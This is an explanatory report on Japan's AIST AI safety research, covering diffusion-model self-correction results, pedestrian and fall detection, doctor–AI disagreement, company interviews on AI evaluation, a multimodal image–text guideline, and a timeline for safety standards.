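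AIRC has continued this line of work in its project on foundation models for the physical world, which runs from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2026. According to AIST, the project uses automatically generated data and an open development environment to make its models more transparent. Yutaka Satoh, one of Kataoka's co-authors, presents the project.

### A text generator that corrects itself

The AI safety commission of 2025–26 also produced work on text generation. In *Principled Self-Correction in Discrete Diffusion*, Asada and Miwa (2026) tried to reduce false statements made by text diffusion models. Most language models write one word after another. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them all in, then repeatedly blanks out some of the words and refills them.

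In ordinary training, the model receives real text with random gaps and learns to restore the missing words. In use, however, the words around the gaps are the model's own guesses, some of them wrong. Asada and Miwa therefore changed the training:

1. The model fills the gaps in a real text, and the training program measures the errors.
2. The program takes the model's version, mistakes included, and blanks out the same proportion of it.
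3. The model fills these gaps, and the program again measures the errors against the real text.
4. The process can continue for more rounds, and training minimises the sum of the errors.

Two or three rounds usually worked best. With five, the faithfulness of news summaries on one dataset fell below that of ordinary training.

Their other change concerns which words to blank out during writing. The baseline chooses them at random. The new method gives each position *i* a score:

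score = *V* + 1.5 × √(log *s* / (*N* + 1))

*V* measures uncertainty, *s* is the number of the current step, and *N* is the number of times the program has already blanked out that position. In the main version, *V* is 1 minus the gap between the probabilities of the two likeliest words. The second part of the formula is a bonus for positions that the program has rarely blanked out. Without it, the program might never revisit a wrong word that the model gave a high probability.

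For example, suppose that at step 13 the model gives the word at one position a probability of 90% and the next most likely word 5%, and the program has blanked out that position three times. At another position the probabilities are 60% and 20%, and the program has blanked it out at all 12 earlier steps. The first position scores 1.35 and the second 1.27, so the program revisits the first position before the second, even though the model is more confident about the word there.

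Asada and Miwa tested both changes on a model with one billion parameters. In the table, XSum and MSNews are summarisation tasks, SQuAD and MSQG involve writing questions about a text, and GSM8K involves solving school maths problems. For the first four, another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how well the output agreed with its source, with scores from 0 to 100. The last column gives the percentage of correct answers.

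| | XSum | MSNews | SQuAD | MSQG | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.2 | 62.6 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 46.9 |
| New training only | 25.7 | 61.2 | 54.9 | 72.7 | 52.8 |
| New choice of words only | 43.6 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 80.0 | 53.6 |
| Both | 47.5 | 69.7 | 76.9 | 80.5 | 57.3 |

The new choice of words accounts for most of the gain on the four writing tasks. The new training helped with maths, but on its own it made all four writing scores worse. One passage in the paper nevertheless credits it with the larger and more stable gains.

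A further comparison on XSum separates the parts of the scoring formula. With the new training, choosing at random which words to redo scores 25.7, choosing by uncertainty alone scores 45.8, and using the full formula scores 47.5. Most of the improvement therefore comes from simply redoing the words the model is least sure of.

The judge is a weak point of the evaluation. It gave full marks for faithfulness to a sample summary that garbles a museum's name, saying Kermit the Frog has gone to "the Smithsonian of American History Museum". The best XSum score corresponds to only about 2.9 on the judge's original scale of 1 to 5.

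Larger models also improved on XSum, from 41.8 to 63.7 with three billion parameters and from 50.9 to 66.2 with eight billion, the largest size Asada and Miwa tested. The new training took 1.5 times as long with two rounds and 2.2 times as long with three, while the new way of choosing words added almost no overhead to text generation. Their comparisons leave out some other methods of self-correction, such as the one in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, which works with any pretrained masked diffusion model.

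### Forgetting, confidence, rules and false alarms

In a May 2026 presentation for AIST, Yutaka Oiwa listed three more results of the commission but gave no measurements. One is selective forgetting, which here means removing the influence of particular training data so that a model does not repeat false information from it. Japan's Cabinet Office had named contamination of data with false, dangerous or secret information as a problem for the project to solve. A convincing test would have to show that the model doesn't repeat the information when a user rephrases the question, and that it hasn't lost other knowledge.

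Another result is a method for estimating how reliable outputs based on large spatial datasets are. These estimates are useful only if they match the error rate, so about 90% of outputs given 90% confidence should be right, including those for places unlike the ones in the training data. The remaining item is a safety evaluation of rule-based alignment, in which developers use written rules to steer a language model's behaviour. It would be useful to know what happens when two rules conflict or no rule fits. Oiwa's list does not have enough detail to settle any of these points.

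Onishi's contribution to the commission concerns detectors that count people in public spaces for safety or crowd management. According to AIST, a detector applied to real scenes finds most people who walk alone, though it misses some in groups. Its more common error is detecting people who aren't there. Traffic cones, street trees and poles can look like pedestrians from a distance, and so can reflections in a marble wall indoors.

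Onishi's team collected images of such objects and trained a detector to treat them as background. The team confirmed that this reduced false detections, but the summary gives no rates. The most important missing figure is how many real people the new detector misses, since a detector that has learned to ignore thin upright shapes might also ignore a person standing still beside a pole. Training on cones and marble walls also may not help much in places with other confusing objects, such as shop-window mannequins. According to the summary, AIST will soon release the dataset.

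### Falls in a living lab

A system that monitors an older person at home has to recognise falls, but recordings of real falls are scarce. People rarely fall, few want cameras in their homes, and researchers can't ask frail volunteers to fall. Homes and habits also vary widely.

*An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (PR Times, 2026) describes how AIST combined two test environments to build a dataset for evaluating the safety of monitoring systems. Researchers first listed the behaviours and events that matter for a resident's safety. They recorded people's behaviour in a physical "living lab", a room or home equipped for research, then used a virtual counterpart to add events that are difficult to record, such as falls and stumbles. The Human-centric AI Lifetech Consortium, a new group that started work in June 2026, plans to use the dataset.

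Simulation lets testers vary one thing at a time. They can repeat the same fall in dim light, behind a table or with the camera in another corner to find out where a fall detector fails. A failure in the simulation is a good reason to investigate, but success is harder to interpret because a simulated fall includes only the movements its designers thought of. A real person may slide slowly off a bed, clutch at a curtain or lie half hidden by a blanket. The detector might also learn to recognise a visual quirk of the simulation instead of the fall.

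AIST has announced the dataset but no detection rates for real falls. Even a modest check would require a fair number of real falls. If a detector caught all 30 in a test of 30 independent real falls, the result would show with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 10% of similar falls.

Measuring the false alarm rate requires a separate test on long recordings of ordinary life. Suppose a resident falls once a year and the system raises one false alarm a week. Carers would answer 52 false alarms for every real fall, and might start to ignore the alarms. A dataset rich in falls wouldn't show this problem, because falls are far more common in it than at home.

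## Explainability in use, and evidence from doctors, companies and expert panels

How people use an AI system depends on what they believe about it and what it shows them. For example, a carer may start to ignore a system's alarms after several false ones. AIST has studied this in medicine, where a doctor usually makes the final decision.

### When a doctor and an AI system disagree

As part of the AI safety commission, AIST and the University of the Ryukyus studied how to reach a final decision when a doctor and an AI system make different diagnoses from the same medical image. According to PR Times, the analysis included ways to build consensus and avoid risk. In discussions with doctors, the researchers worked out what extra information and reasons the system should display and what kind of interface would help, then turned the results into design guidelines.

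They also confirmed that people who make the final decision may misjudge how accurate the AI is, and that this can affect how they use it. The announcement doesn't give the number of doctors or the size of the effect. The discussions show only what doctors think would help them. Testing whether those reasons improve diagnoses would require a trial in which some doctors see them and others don't.

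A doctor who underestimates an AI's accuracy can lose the benefit of using it. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, a doctor is right about 85% of images and the AI about 90%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 22% of the images. The AI is right in 61% of these disagreements, so a doctor with no other information should accept its answer. A doctor who thinks the AI is only 75% accurate would expect it to be right in about 35% of them and would keep the original diagnosis every time, so the AI would not improve the doctor's accuracy.

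A doctor who always accepts the AI's answer is right on 90% of the images, but at least one of the two is right on 98.5%. To get closer to that figure, the doctor has to recognise when the AI is wrong in a disagreement, and an explanation could help with this. If the system marks the part of the image behind its diagnosis and the mark falls on a surgical clip, the doctor has a reason to overrule it. But an explanation that looks equally convincing for right and wrong answers only makes doctors more likely to agree with the AI.

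*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a study from outside AIST, covers 1,300 assessments of ear images. In 499 of them, the clinician's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. Clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these cases and were right in 96% of them, but they were right in only 32% of the 104 cases where they rejected it. Otology professors rejected it more often than junior doctors did, but were right in only 11 of their 26 rejections. Overall, AI support corrected 384 errors and turned 46 correct diagnoses into wrong ones. These clinicians would have done better to reject the AI's answer less often, but only because this AI was very accurate.

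Other doctors are far more sceptical. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used a tool for finding bleeding in the skull. About half trusted it when it agreed with them, but only two did when it contradicted their first impression. Their distrust may have been reasonable, since only 12 found its false alarms acceptably rare.

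Trust also changes with time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), radiologists at first rejected 30% of the lung clots that an AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of the AI's findings, while others accepted nearly all. The decline in rejections could mean that the radiologists had learned how good the AI was, or that they had stopped checking it so carefully. A design guideline based on a single round of discussions can't reflect such a change, so hospitals would need to keep measuring it.

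The interface between doctors and AI also matters. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, who found that doctors and AI together outperformed both the doctor alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Results were better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. The paper also cites interviews by Hassan and colleagues, in which clinicians considered explanations essential, especially when they disagreed with the AI. This supports AIST's decision to study disagreement.

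### Why demonstrations do not become services

Many companies that try generative AI never get a service to users. Citadel AI, a partner in the safety commission, interviewed 28 companies about why a working service is harder to build than a demonstration. It presented early results in two sets of slides that AIST put online in autumn 2025.

The main obstacle is evaluation. In slides AIST released in September, Asei Sugiyama of Citadel AI explains that nobody can write down exactly what the system should do, and that people mostly discover their criteria by looking at outputs. The criteria also change as people review more outputs. For instance, a team testing a customer-service chatbot may start by checking facts, then find a factually correct answer that promises a refund the company doesn't offer, which gives the team a new criterion and makes its earlier test results out of date.

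Sugiyama therefore recommends building prototypes quickly and including subject experts in the development team. The experts can't put all their know-how into words at the start, but they can say what is wrong with an answer. Each case they review becomes a test case, and another language model can apply their written criteria to further outputs.

For safety, Sugiyama suggests a procedure from ordinary risk management:

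1. List the ways people might use the system.
2. Analyse the risks of each use.
3. Decide whether to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept each risk.
4. Offer only the uses that appear safe.
5. Monitor what happens.

The online pharmacy YOJO sells non-prescription medicines through a messaging app. It sorts customers' enquiries with rules and a language model, and its automated workflow handles only the kinds it can deal with safely.

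Companies also have organisational problems. According to the slides AIST released in October, a company typically has one small team for AI governance, which can't test everything by hand and doesn't know how much testing is enough. The team can update the rules promptly, but other staff may not read them. Isobe's bounds offer some guidance for classifiers, but these companies have nothing comparable for a chatbot that answers in free text.

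Citadel AI concluded that a general-purpose measure of quality would be hard to create because each use requires different criteria. In *WG2 2025年度 課題対策事例集* (2026), a casebook from AI品質マネジメントイニシアティブ, a company consortium connected with AIST, Sugiyama also names the lack of clear criteria for free text as the biggest problem. Sugiyama wrote both, so the casebook isn't independent confirmation.

The interviews are less convincing about what makes companies succeed. Citadel AI reports that success is more likely when senior managers both lead AI governance and promote the use of AI. But it chose companies that were already advanced users, and companies that gave up might have had equally committed managers. Managers may also take more interest in governance once a product is doing well. Many of the examples in the September slides come from the companies' own talks and blog posts, which are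 less likely to mention failures.

Citadel AI also has a commercial interest. It sells software for testing AI, filtering its inputs and outputs, and reporting on governance, and it advertises this software in the October slides. Its findings that manual testing is impractical and that evaluation must be continuous are plausible, but they are also reasons to buy the software. The conclusion about general-purpose measures is somewhat more credible because it is less obviously a sales argument.

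By early April 2026 Citadel AI had published its final guide and company cases, which draw on interviews with more than 20 companies, according to AI News NQ Analysis' *Report on the Results of the NEDO Project* (2026). It also tested the advice by building a chatbot that helps foreign residents and others with administrative procedures and shows the sources of its answers. Another partner, Corpy & Co., wrote a safety evaluation procedure in line with ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It tried the procedure on a customer-support system that handles images and text, using red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

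### Matching words to images

Agreeing on criteria is even harder when a system describes images, because people differ about what is important in a picture. AIST's multimodal guideline of March 2026 is meant to give them a common vocabulary. It is the work of AIST's quality committee, which now has 23 members, most of them from AIST and large companies such as Hitachi, Toyota and Fujitsu. The members relied on their personal judgement as engineers, so the guideline shows what experienced practitioners consider useful, but it provides no experimental evidence that it improves products.

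The central idea is cross-modal reference ability, the ability to match things in an image with the words that refer to them. AIST divides it into four levels:

| Level | What the system must get right | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether something is present, and what kind of thing it is | The text mentions a bicycle, but the image shows a car |
| 2 | Which property belongs to which thing | A red car and a white house become "a red house" |
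| 3 | How things relate to each other or to the frame | A desk on a man's right appears in the text on his left |
| 4 | What the scene means | The text describes a festival as a riot |

Developers choose the lowest level sufficient for the job. AIST advises them to use Level 4 only when they can't avoid it, and to break an abstract judgement down into things people can check. For example, "the crowd is in a panic" might become "people are running in different directions" and "some have fallen".

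The levels apply only to what both an image and a text can express, such as objects, colours, numbers and positions. A photograph can't show that a jacket is waterproof, for example. AIST wants developers to test such claims separately, since otherwise they might fail a model for missing something that isn't in the image.

AIST recommends testing in two stages. The first is a quick check of whether the model can find the right picture for a text and the right text for a picture. For example, if the right picture is among the first five results for 92 of 100 captions, the score is 92%. A model could score well and still confuse "a red car by a white house" with "a white car by a red house" if the collection contains only one of the two pictures. The second stage uses deliberately similar examples to test the required levels directly, and whether the system passes depends only on this stage.

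Developers who replace or retrain the part of a model that connects images with language should repeat both stages, because a change that may look minor can easily affect Levels 2 and 3. AIST advises that, before release, developers run the system alongside the existing process without acting on its output, then offer it to a limited group of users.

### An inspection assistant, sentence by sentence

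AIST works through three fictional cases: writing product descriptions for an online shop, inspecting bridges and tunnels, and moderating posts on social media. The inspection case shows most clearly how the required level depends on the user. In it, the system drafts text from images and earlier records, and a person checks the draft and makes the final decision.

A new inspector mainly needs help to avoid missing common kinds of damage, for which AIST considers Levels 1 and 2 sufficient. A chief engineer wants to know how several signs of damage fit together, whether the damage is getting worse and what to repair first. That requires Levels 2 and 3, with as little of Level 4 as possible. A draft for the chief engineer might contain these sentences:

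| Sentence | Level | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a crack in the concrete." | 1 | Compare it with an expert's labels |
| "The girder is rusty, and the pipe is not." | 2 | Compare it with labels for each part |
| "The crack begins just below the bearing." | 3 | Compare it with positions marked on the image |
| "This section may need early repair." | 4 | Ask engineers whether the findings justify it |
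| "The last repair was in 2011." | None | Look up the maintenance record |

AIST asks developers to separate evidence from opinion in the output, and to label each sentence in the evaluation data by whether the image supports it. In this draft, three sentences describe what the image shows, one is an opinion and one needs a cited document. An engineer who disagrees with the repair advice can check the first three to see whether the system misread the image or drew the wrong conclusion. This kind of explanation doesn't require anyone to understand the model's internals, but it also doesn't show how the model produced the advice, which may have had little to do with the crack.

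The boundaries between the levels are not always clear. The new inspector's assistant has to report where the damage is, and AIST puts this requirement at Level 2 because it treats position as a property of the damage. But AIST's definition of Level 3 includes where things are in the frame, so two companies could assign the same requirement to different levels.

For new inspectors, AIST suggests measuring how often the system gets the presence, position and name of the damage right. For chief engineers, it suggests judging whether the repair advice is sound and whether the wording expresses the right degree of confidence. It also suggests measuring inspection time and how much inspectors agree, though agreement doesn't establish accuracy because inspectors may all accept the same wrong draft. AIST sets no passing scores. The cases are fictional, so they don't show that the method catches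 more damage.

The guideline is voluntary and covers only systems that receive an input, call the model once and return text. These systems may look something up or do a calculation, but they may not change anything outside themselves. The guideline excludes agents that act repeatedly on their own, such as an assistant that sends a drone to take a closer picture of a crack and then revises its own report.

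The postponed advice on security matters most in the moderation case, because people who post forbidden material have a motive to alter an image or its caption until the system lets it through. A company could follow all of AIST's advice on that case without testing whether such alterations get past the system.

### Less time to write standards

Yutaka Oiwa argues that generative AI moves so fast that there is far less time to develop standards for it than there was for earlier technologies. The dates in the table come from the slides for Oiwa's talk of May 2026, which AIST prepared for an AI safety event:

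| Technology | Rise | Risks become clear | AIST's first guideline | Standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional software | 1965 or the 1970s | Gradually, over about 30 years | None | 2000 |
| Deep learning | 2012 | About 2019 | Begun 2016, published 2020 | About 2024 |
| Generative AI | About 2022 | About 2023–24 | Begun 2023, published 2025 | Unknown |

Oiwa compares 30 years for conventional software and 12 for deep learning with "only two to three years" for generative AI. These periods aren't quite comparable, because the first two end with an international standard or technical report, while Oiwa puts question marks in that place for generative AI. AIST's guidelines allow a fairer comparison. The first appeared eight years after the rise of deep learning, and the one on generative AI appeared three years after generative AI's rise.

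Another problem is that AIST had no head start on generative AI. It started work on deep learning about three years before the risks became clear, and published a guideline about a year afterwards. It started work on generative AI just as the risks were appearing, though by these dates it didn't write any more slowly than before.

Oiwa's answer is to work on three time scales at once. AIST would help companies test the products they are about to release, make multimodal systems and agents safer in themselves, and study what might come after agents. For the last of these it has drawn up a medium-term AI risk outlook, which covers the next five to ten years and has a research agenda of 15 items. They fall roughly into five groups:

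- **Rules and values:** spell out unstated assumptions (1), rewrite laws and standards in a form that machines can read (2), and study how AI systems represent safety and ethics (3).
- **The real world:** improve AI's poor grasp of real-world phenomena (4), generalise beyond the scenarios that people can list (5), connect learning from cases with general principles (6), and find safety measures that work in more than one field (7).
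- **Limits:** detect and suppress behaviour outside a system's intended scope (8), and develop systems that recognise their limits and defer judgement (9).
- **Culture and context:** describe regional and cultural differences systematically (10), detect when a system's behaviour doesn't suit its context (11), and find principles for handling such differences (12).
- **Change:** combine technical, organisational and social measures (13), keep safety methods working when new kinds of model appear (14), and plan research and investment for sudden shifts in technology (15).

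Some of these items continue AIST's current work. The fifth concerns the limits of choosing test cases, which is Kitamura's field. The ninth could help the doctor in the Ryukyus study, who would benefit from an AI that declined to answer when it was likely to be wrong. Others are new to AIST's guidelines, including the danger that many separate agents will interfere with one another in the real world, which Oiwa calls a key point of the outlook.

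One objection to a committee's guidance is that it goes out of date quickly, and recent events support this. In October 2026 a government panel began revising Japan's general guidelines for AI businesses to deal with agents and robots, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化* (2026). The new version is due in March 2027, and the draft includes measures to minimise an agent's permissions and to stop it when something goes wrong. AIST's multimodal guideline, published seven months before the panel met, excludes agents. Japan's AISI issued version 1.20 of its safety evaluation guide in July 2026 and a separate guide for AI in robots later that month.

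The objection applies most strongly to detailed advice about particular kinds of system. AIST has kept its three layers of quality since 2020 while changing the lists under each heading, and the committee could apply them to images and text within a year. Frequent updates are also a sensible way to maintain guidance if companies read them, but Citadel AI's interviews suggest that many employees don't.

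Anticipating risks would help AIST make up some of its lost time, but only if the forecasts are specific enough to act on. "Keep safety methods working when new kinds of model appear" is good advice whatever happens, so no future event could show that the forecast behind it was wrong. The work also needs longer funding than the safety commission offered, as AIST's contract ran for less than a year. AIST plans to revise the outlook after discussions in Japan and with research groups in Cambridge, Edinburgh and elsewhere. If a later version stated which risks AIST expected and by when, other researchers could check its predictions.
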